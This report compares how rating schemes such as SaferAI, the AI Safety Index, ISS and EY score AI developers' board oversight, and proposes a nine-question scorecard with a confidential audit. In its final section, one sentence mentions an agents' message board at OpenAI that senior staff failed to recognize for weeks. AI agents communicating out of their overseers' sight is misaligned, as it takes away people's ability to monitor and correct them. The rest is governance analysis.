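| Criterion | Weight of governance | Weight of its group | Weight within the group | Share of the total |
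| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board committee oversees decisions involving risk | 25% | 20% (oversight) | 50% | 2.5% |
| A system reports risk to senior management and the board | 25% | 20% (advice and challenge) | 17% | 0.85% |

A developer that abolished its board's risk committee and stopped reporting risks to directors would therefore lose at most 3.35 points out of 100 on these criteria. It might lose less, because the reporting criterion also covers senior management. A framework that described thorough reports to executives but contained little about directors could still earn some credit.

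The other half of the oversight group concerns governing bodies outside the board. Anthropic scored 25% for its board committee and 75% for other bodies, thanks to the Trust. OpenAI scored 90% for its board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and nothing for other bodies. Their oversight scores were:

Anthropic: 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 50

OpenAI: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45

Anthropic scored higher on oversight because of the Trust, which, unlike the SSC, cannot itself block an ordinary release. The averaging treats the two bodies as interchangeable, though someone worried about a particular release would much rather have the SSC, and someone worried that executives would pack the board with allies might prefer the Trust. The lead hardly affects the totals, since oversight carries 5% of the weight and a five-point lead adds only a quarter of a point.

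OpenAI also had little left to gain on board oversight. It already had 90% on that criterion, which is worth 2.5 points, so the legal backing that the SSC gained in October 2025 could have added at most 0.25 points, even though it was probably the largest increase in any AI board committee's authority so far.

Anthropic had more room to improve. Raising its board-committee score from 25% to 90% would add about 1.6 points to its total. Its board now has a safety and risk committee, but the main source on it is the prospectus, and SaferAI rates companies' frameworks. Anthropic would probably need to describe the committee's job in its framework to get credit for it.

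Another criterion, worth about 1.6% of the total, covers protocols for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Anthropic and Meta each scored 75% on it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 50%, and xAI 10%. At Anthropic and Meta, executives made these decisions. A developer can therefore score well with a clear procedure even if directors have no part in it. A clear procedure gives directors no authority, though it does help them know when a decision is coming so that they can object.

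On risk governance overall, Anthropic scored 48%, OpenAI 38%, xAI 23%, Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15%. xAI's third place is surprising for a company controlled by one person. About 9 of its 23 points came from naming someone responsible for each key risk and from its procedures for escalating incidents, each of which scored 75%. Both practices are sensible, but they concern how employees divide up work and pass it on, so xAI could have earned the same two scores with an entirely passive board.

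Stelling and colleagues later scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven developers scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. This lack of clarity about who decides is more directly relevant to boards' powers than most of the scores are.

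A developer that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% for risk governance, where the median was 20%. Governance had the widest gap of the four dimensions, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying arrangements that other developers already have. Moving from the median to the best available score on governance alone would add almost 14 points to a developer's overall score.

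That calculation assumes governance still carries a quarter of the total, and the published results support this. The best available scores for the four dimensions are 75%, 54%, 47% and 28%, which average exactly 51%. There are still 65 criteria, and board-level oversight is still a separate part of the governance dimension. If the weights inside that dimension are also unchanged, the two board criteria still carry about 3.35% of the total.

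### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is governance and accountability. That domain has four indicators:

- company structure and mandate
- how openly the company publishes its whistleblowing policy
- the quality of that policy
- the company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers

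Only the indicator on structure and mandate is mainly about how the company is controlled. It covers the company's legal form, its stated purpose, and any unusual body with power over the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and explains the Trust's right to choose a growing share of directors. The institute labels the Anthropic entry unchanged since summer 2025, although the board's membership changed in April and May 2026.

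None of the 37 indicators is specifically about directors' shareholdings, the board's authority over a release, or regular reports to directors. A panelist could still consider any of these when judging a company's structure. The whistleblowing indicators cover one way information might reach the board. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), one item rates whether reports go to an impartial recipient, ideally one attached to the board, and no company scored above 6 out of 10 on it. Google has since reached 8.

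The institute also sends companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered in 2026 and xAI did not. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing, and three about internal use of models. No section is about boards. The institute could ask how many times directors discussed a model before its release, which a company could answer in a few minutes.

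For the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, seven experts read the evidence and grade each domain from A to F. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. They judge companies against absolute standards, so every company could fail. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

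Panelists' choice of weights can change a governance grade a lot. Suppose two panelists agree that a developer deserves an A (4.0) for structure and a D (1.0) on all three whistleblowing indicators. One who weights the four indicators equally would give 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.75, a C-. The other, who thinks structure matters most to governance and gives it three-quarters of the weight, would give 3.25, a B.

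Fixed weights would make the grades easier to interpret, but SaferAI's could not change when the SSC gained legal backing, whereas a panelist can decide that a new power matters a great deal. The institute could keep its panel's discretion and publish the range of grades for each domain, because a C that all seven panelists agreed on would be more informative than one that averaged several Bs and Ds.

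The table compares the institute's grades, from July 2026, with SaferAI's governance scores from a year earlier.

| Developer | SaferAI: risk governance, 2025 | Index: governance and accountability, 2026 | Index: overall, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 48% | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 38% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | C- | C |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 23% | F | F |

Anthropic leads both lists, followed by OpenAI, but xAI falls from third of the five to last. Changes at xAI between the two dates may explain some of the drop, but it mostly reflects differences in what the two scorecards measure. SaferAI gave xAI credit for its written procedures, while three of the institute's four indicators concern whistleblowing, where xAI's policy averaged 1.0 out of 10.

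The index covers risk governance in its safety-frameworks domain, which has the same four parts as SaferAI's ratings. The institute also published SaferAI's scores as evidence in 2025. A strong board committee may therefore raise a developer's grade for safety frameworks without changing its governance grade, so both grades are useful to someone who wants to know about OpenAI's SSC.

Overall grades can also depend on small differences. OpenAI's average was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven panelists graded every domain and the domains count equally, three panelists could have lifted OpenAI to a C+ by each raising one domain grade by one step. Anthropic was similarly close to a B-. A one-step difference between companies, or from one edition to the next, therefore doesn't mean much.

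The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's prospectus. The governance grades therefore do not reflect the Anthropic founders' new voting control or what the company's directors own.

### Tools for ordinary companies

Investors have rated boards for decades, and they can use the same tools for AI developers that list their shares. ISS and Glass Lewis advise investors on how to vote at annual meetings. EY, an accounting firm, tracks what large companies disclose about their boards. All three work mainly from securities filings, so they can cover Alphabet and Meta now, and Anthropic once it files a proxy statement, but they can't cover OpenAI.

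ISS found that 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI. Because the count measures disclosure, it would omit a company whose directors discuss AI at every meeting but whose filings never mention it, and it might include a company with one sentence on the subject in its proxy statement. For most of the 3,048 companies, AI is a tool they buy from other companies, and leaving it to management may be reasonable.

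Disclosure is much more common among the biggest companies. In *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), EY reviewed filings by companies in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest in the United States by revenue, and found that 48% mentioned AI as part of the board's oversight of risk, up from 16% a year earlier. The share that had given a board committee responsibility for AI rose from 11% to 40%. Some of these boards probably changed how they oversee AI, but others may have changed only their disclosures, and readers can't tell which from the filings alone.

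Glass Lewis reviewed what companies in the S&P 100, another group of very large US companies, disclosed in their filings about overseeing AI. Under its 2025 voting guidelines, it normally won't recommend voting against directors over their oversight of AI, but it may do so if poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders. In terms of the delay model, Glass Lewis responds to losses in the company's value, V, after they have happened. An AI model that greatly harmed other people without affecting the share price would not meet the test of material harm to shareholders.

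EY's work on cybersecurity comes closer to measuring what directors are told. It records whether a company discloses how often management reports to the board on cyber risk, and separates companies that give an actual interval, such as quarterly or at least annually, from those that use words like "regularly". A stated interval lets readers estimate how long directors wait for news. Anthropic's 2024 promise to update its board "regularly" on breaches of its policy would fall into the vague group.

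This method could quickly be adapted to AI developers. The items might be the stated interval between safety reports to directors, the deadline for telling directors about a serious incident, and whether anyone outside management may contact them directly. Most developers would score badly at first because they have published so little. Each could raise its score by adding a few sentences to its framework, and California law would then give it a reason to keep those commitments.

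Ordinary governance ratings include directors' shareholdings and usually treat them as a good thing. In *Corporate Governance and Firm Valuation* (2006), Lawrence Brown and Marcus Caylor used ISS data to score companies on 51 items. A company earned a point if all directors with more than a year's service owned stock, and another if its officers and directors together held between 1% and 30% of the shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei's holdings alone would probably put Anthropic in that range.

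In the delay model, by contrast, large holdings make a board less cautious. A rating of AI developers could deduct points for them, or report each director's stake in dollars and let readers decide. Dollar figures would be better, since a single point can't show the difference between Hastings's stake and Amodei's.

### What each instrument covers

Every scorecard here that produces a total adds or averages its items, which can hide a single fatal weakness. A developer with full marks from SaferAI on everything except reporting risk to executives and directors would score 99.15%. If its directors learned of a dangerous model only after its release, they would be too late to prevent the release, however good their committee was. Someone who cares mainly about the board would do better to read the individual item scores, especially the lowest.

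The grid shows which features each instrument measures. "Partly" means that an item touches on the feature without measuring it directly.

| Instrument | Directors' financial stakes | Powers beyond appointing the chief executive | Information flow to directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | No | No | No |
| SaferAI | No | Partly: a board committee and other oversight bodies | Partly: reports to senior management and the board |
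| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | No separate indicator | Partly: company structure and mandate | Partly: whistleblowing |
| Brown and Caylor's score | Yes, but counts ownership as a strength | No | No |
| ISS's count of AI oversight | No | No: only whether the board discloses an oversight role | No |
| Glass Lewis's reading of S&P 100 filings | No | No: only disclosed oversight roles | No |
| EY's counts | No | Partly: whether a committee has responsibility for AI | Yes for cyber risk: whether and how often management reports |

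## Whether the ratings measure real oversight

A board can score well because it oversees the company well, because the company publishes a lot, or because the rater was generous. Only good oversight makes a dangerous release less likely. Ratings of AI developers have problems with both validity (whether they measure what they claim to measure) and reliability (whether different raters would reach roughly the same result).

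### Silence and disclosure

The Future of Life Institute gives 0 for any whistleblowing item on which it finds no information. Five of the 29 items cover how a company runs its reporting system, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI got 24 zeros out of 25 on these. One item covers whether a company has a policy on how long it keeps complaints. Google and Meta both scored 0 on it, although Sarbanes-Oxley requires Alphabet and Meta to have procedures for accounting complaints that cover retention. The zeros probably mean only that the companies haven't published these procedures.

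The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Because a private policy can hide restrictive terms, the institute has good reason to rate disclosure and penalize companies that keep their policies private, but that doesn't make the ratings a measure of oversight.

Other raters assume the best about what companies haven't disclosed. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance before the prospectus appeared. It expected the prospectus to show whether the founders would get special voting control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status, and said the score could then range from 5.5 to 8.5. The score could fall by 2.5 points but rise by only 0.5, so PitchBook had already assumed that most of the answers would be favorable.

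### Claims taken on trust

Google has no public whistleblowing policy. The index cites Google's answers to the institute's survey as the source for the company's whistleblowing scores, which include a 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives. The institute says it cannot verify companies' individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation".

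The ratings panel can partly check companies' policies against their practice, because another indicator uses news reports and past cases to assess how companies have treated employees who spoke up. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies, and they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This check works only when a dispute becomes public, so it would miss a complaint that executives kept quiet.

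SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that the scores they assign measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is.

### Old entries

*Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board* (Das, 2026) reports that Anthropic appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026. Anthropic announced that the Trust had now chosen four of its seven directors, a majority. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for another 50 days, but its Summer 2026 entry on Anthropic's structure still describes the majority as a future event. The entry also omits Jay Kreps's resignation in May.

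The institute labels the entry as unchanged since summer 2025, so a careful reader can see how old it is. The effect on Anthropic's grade was probably small, because the panelists knew the Trust was due to get its majority.

The entry on OpenAI may have mattered more. It says that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its role after the October 2025 restructuring, but does not mention that the agreement with California's attorney general gives the committee power to halt a release. The whole entry for Meta is "For-profit company", so a panelist who relied on it would not learn that Mark Zuckerberg can replace every director.

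### Raters who disagree

SaferAI rated all five developers in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute rated them most recently in its winter 2025 edition. The "place" columns show each developer's rank among the five.

| Developer | SaferAI, overall | Place | AI Safety Index, overall | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | C+ | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C+ | 2 |
| Meta | 22% | 3 | D | 5 |
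| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C | 3 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | D | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.7, but nearly all of it comes from agreement about the top two developers. Of the three pairs among the other three developers, the raters agree on only one, placing Google DeepMind ahead of xAI. Timing explains part of the disagreement, since xAI published a fuller framework in August 2025, after SaferAI's ratings.

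The gap can be much wider on a single topic. SaferAI's scores for a "strong speak-up culture", which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, were 90% for Anthropic, 75% for xAI, 1% for OpenAI, and zero for Google DeepMind and Meta. A year later, the institute's own ratings of whistleblowing policies put xAI far behind the other four. SaferAI scored the text of safety frameworks, and xAI had written that its employees have whistleblower protections. The institute compared policies against detailed standards. Both results may be accurate, but readers would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether an xAI engineer could safely warn the board.

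A rater's report can also be inconsistent. In the Summer 2026 index, OpenAI's average of 2.28 is a C in the results table but a C+ in the text above it. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so it is unclear whether its grade fell or stayed the same.

Each method has a reasonable defense. SaferAI publishes its reasoning, so critics can see exactly where they disagree. The Future of Life Institute lets its experts choose their own weights so that they can emphasize what they consider critical, though it acknowledges that this makes their grades less consistent.

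### Rating OpenAI's board in October 2023

Ideally, a rating would warn of trouble before it happens. OpenAI's board of October 2023 is a good test because much has since come out about it. The table compares what a rater could have learned then with what became public later.

| Feature | Public in October 2023 | Known later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | OpenAI said that its independent directors held no equity and that Sam Altman had only a small indirect interest | Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Helen Toner says the board did not know |
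| Powers | The nonprofit's board controlled the company and chose its own successors | The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make it last |
| Information | Nothing about regular reports to directors | Toner says directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter |

A rater using AI Lab Watch's 2024 board items would probably have given this board most of the points for stakes and powers, but none for information. Its average score would have made it look like one of the best boards in the industry.

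The score for directors' financial stakes would have been somewhat useful, since OpenAI's three outside directors, who had no equity, were willing to act despite the enormous damage to the company. But Ilya Sutskever, who worked there and had a stake, voted with them, so the lack of equity can't fully explain the vote.

OpenAI's zero for information matched a real weakness. Its directors said they dismissed Altman because his lack of candor had hindered their oversight. But Google and Meta had probably published no more about what their directors were told. If so, they would also have scored zero, and the score could not have shown which company was about to have a crisis.

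The score for powers would have been badly misleading. OpenAI's board had the authority it claimed, but it lost the dispute because the staff could leave together for Microsoft. To predict this, a rater would have had to ask questions that none of the scorecards includes: who would take over in the week after a dismissal, where the staff could go, and whether a business partner already had a license to the technology.

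This is only one case, and it is easy to think of the right questions once the answers are known.

### Research on ordinary governance ratings

Finance researchers have tested governance ratings on thousands of ordinary companies. In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied about 1,500 large US companies a year during the 1990s. They gave each company one point for each of 24 possible provisions that weakened shareholders' rights, such as staggered terms for directors. Shareholders had the strongest rights at companies with five points or fewer and the weakest at those with 14 or more. An investor who bought shares in the first group and bet against the second would have earned an extra 8.5% a year, after adjusting for common risk factors.

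This made governance scores look very powerful, but later researchers found several problems:

- *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell, traced the link with lower company value to six of the 24 provisions. The other 18 added nothing.
- In *Does Weak Governance Cause Weak Stock Returns?* (2006), John Core, Wayne Guay and Tjomme Rusticus confirmed that companies with weak shareholder rights had worse operating results. But analysts had expected those results, so unpleasant surprises about governance could not explain the stock returns.
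- Shane Johnson, Theodore Moorman and Sorin Sorescu compared companies with others in the same industry in *A Reexamination of Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2009), and the extra return disappeared.
- Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang found in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (2013) that the pattern was gone in 2000–2008. They argue that investors had learned to take governance into account.

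In *Rating the Ratings* (2010), Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker tested whether several firms' commercial governance ratings of US companies from the end of 2005 predicted later events, including corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits, operating performance and stock returns. They concluded that the ratings did not predict these outcomes well enough to support what most of the rating firms claimed. Different firms' ratings of the same company were only weakly related, and ISS's ratings had little or no relation to its own voting advice.

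These results are discouraging for anyone who rates AI developers, because the commercial firms had more staff, better data and decades of practice. But the 2009 study by Bebchuk and colleagues gives some hope, because a few well-chosen items did as well as the full list.

### Why safety ratings are harder to test

Daines and colleagues could check ratings against lawsuits and corrected accounts because, among thousands of companies, some have these problems every year. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a catastrophe may never happen at any of them, so it may never be possible to check their ratings against one.

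Suppose that a developer with a weak board has a 4% chance of a disaster each year, and one with a strong board has a 1% chance. Researchers watch five developers for ten years, with 25 company-years under each kind of board. Even though the risk is four times as high under weak boards, there is only about a 55% chance that developers with weak boards would have more disasters than those with strong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need about 840 company-years, which would mean watching five developers for about 168 years.

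The results of board oversight are also hard to observe. If a board persuades management to fix a model before release, outsiders don't see the harm this prevented. Stock returns can't be used to measure safety because they mostly leave out harm to people outside the company.

Raters could instead test their scores against smaller, more frequent events. After each serious incident, they could find out how soon the directors learned of it and check whether boards with high scores for information learned sooner. This would take years rather than centuries, but it assumes that boards that handle smaller incidents well would also handle a catastrophe well.

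### A nine-question sheet

A better scorecard would separate the three features and show how strong the evidence is for each answer. The sheet below has three questions per feature, scored as follows:

- 0: undisclosed
- 1: the company asserts it
- 2: a binding document or a law requires it
- 3: evidence shows it in use

If documents show that a safeguard doesn't exist, the answer also scores 0 but is marked "absent", so readers can tell a company with a known weakness from one that has published nothing.

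The scores are an illustration based on the public record at the start of December 2026, and nobody has published them as a rating.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stakes** | | |
| Are all directors' holdings public? | 2: prospectus | 0: mostly private |
| Are members of the safety committee free of any stake? | 0, absent: both have one | 0: undisclosed, though one member ran a customer as of 2024 |
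| Must directors ignore investors' returns in safety decisions? | 0, absent: they must balance them against other interests | 2: agreement with California |
| **Powers** | | |
| Can directors dismiss the chief executive? | 2: Delaware law | 2: used in 2023, but reversed within days |
| Can directors block a release? | 1: company policy, for certain Risk Reports | 3: two formal delays |
| Can directors stop training or internal use? | 0 | 0: the contract is private |
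| **Information** | | |
| Do directors get test results before a release? | 1: promised in 2024 for certain decisions | 3: requests for data have delayed models |
| Is there a deadline for telling directors of a serious incident? | 0 | 0 |
| Must employees' warnings reach directors? | 2: California law | 2: California law |

Out of nine points per feature, Anthropic gets 2 for stakes, 3 for powers and 3 for information. OpenAI gets 2, 5 and 5.

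OpenAI comes out ahead on this sheet, whereas the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and OpenAI a C. This does not show that the panel was wrong, because both of OpenAI's 3s rest on testimony by one witness, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Without that trial, OpenAI's score would fall to 2 for the power to block a release and to 1 for access to test results, and its lead would shrink from four points to one.

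The choice of questions also affects the ratings. None of the nine covers who chooses the directors, which is where Anthropic's structure is strongest. If the question about dismissal were replaced with one about whether a body independent of management elects most directors, Anthropic would score 3 because the Trust has already used that power. If OpenAI scored 2 on the new question, as it did on the old one, the two companies would tie if the trial evidence were excluded.

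Some of the scores are debatable. Another rater might give OpenAI a 3 for dismissing Altman, because the board did remove him, or a 1, because the dismissal didn't last. Two people should score each sheet separately and publish both sets of scores, so that readers can see where the scores depend on judgement.

### Why the features should stay separate

Suppose one developer scores 9 for stakes, 9 for powers and 0 for information, while another scores 6 on each. Both total 18 out of 27. The first board would be willing and able to stop a dangerous model, but there is no evidence that it would be told about one.

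The three-condition model suggests multiplying the scores as fractions of nine. The first developer then gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the second gets about 0.30. If the first developer scored three points lower on powers and three points higher on information, its sum would stay at 18, but its product would rise from 0 to 0.22.

The three scores measure the strength of the evidence, so their product should not be read as the chance of stopping a disaster. A developer whose reports to directors were excellent but private would get 0 for information, and multiplying the scores would then give the whole board a 0. Printing the three scores side by side avoids both problems. Even then, a feature's subtotal can hide a zero, such as the one both companies get for the missing deadline for incident reports, so readers also need the individual answers.

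### How companies could game the sheet

A developer that had published nothing could add nine vague sentences to its website and go from 0 to 9 points, a third of the maximum, without changing anything about how its board works. Raters could prevent this by counting only 2s and 3s in the subtotals. Anthropic's subtotals would then be 2, 2 and 2, and OpenAI's would be 2, 5 and 5.

A company can also make a binding promise that is too weak to matter. A 90-day deadline for telling directors about incidents would score 2 but be useless for a model due out next month. A committee might ask for a one-day delay that nobody minds, just to earn a 3. Sharma proposes a harder test for investors: whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. A rater could reserve the 3 for a power that directors had used at some loss to the company.

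But that rule would miss directors whose objections management always accepts in advance, because they would never have a costly dispute to show. Companies could run drills instead. The committee would order a halt to a model in testing, and an outside observer would record how long the order took to reach the engineers and whether anyone tried to get around it. A drill would be good evidence of the committee's authority to stop a model, but weaker evidence of its willingness to do so, since everyone would know the halt was temporary.

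Companies can also weaken a commitment and hope that nobody compares the versions. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Raters should therefore keep old scores public, with the date of each score and the document it was based on.

### What a confidential audit could check

Even an honest company can't disclose everything, because board papers can include descriptions of security flaws, personal complaints and details that would help someone misuse a model. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the papers and publish only the conclusions.

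The most useful check would compare the date staff first noticed each serious incident with the date directors heard about it. An auditor could also compare an engineer's original warning with the page that reached the board to see what management had left out. If directors had heard on time about all 30 incidents in a random sample, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate of late or missing reports was below about 10%. The company could publish that figure without describing any of the incidents.

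An auditor could also examine directors' private finances. Directors who refused to publish their fund interests, family companies and charitable accounts might still show them to one person bound by confidentiality. At OpenAI, the auditor could read the unpublished contract that gives the SSC its approval right and report which decisions it covers.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer gets a truly independent review even of its safety evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. These evaluators could learn a lot about the models, but they would need access to board papers and directors to judge the board's oversight.

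Who hires the auditor also matters. In its 2026 survey, the institute asks companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator, and its reviewers note that some developers pay the people who test their models. A board committee, or better still a regulator, should choose the auditor and set the scope of the audit.

Auditors would still miss incidents that nobody had logged. Senior staff at OpenAI did not recognize the agents' message board for weeks, so a check of serious incidents in June 2026 might well have passed the company. An audit also cannot establish how directors would behave in a crisis worse than any they have faced. It could record what they did the last few times safety and revenue conflicted, which is probably the best evidence of willingness anyone could get.
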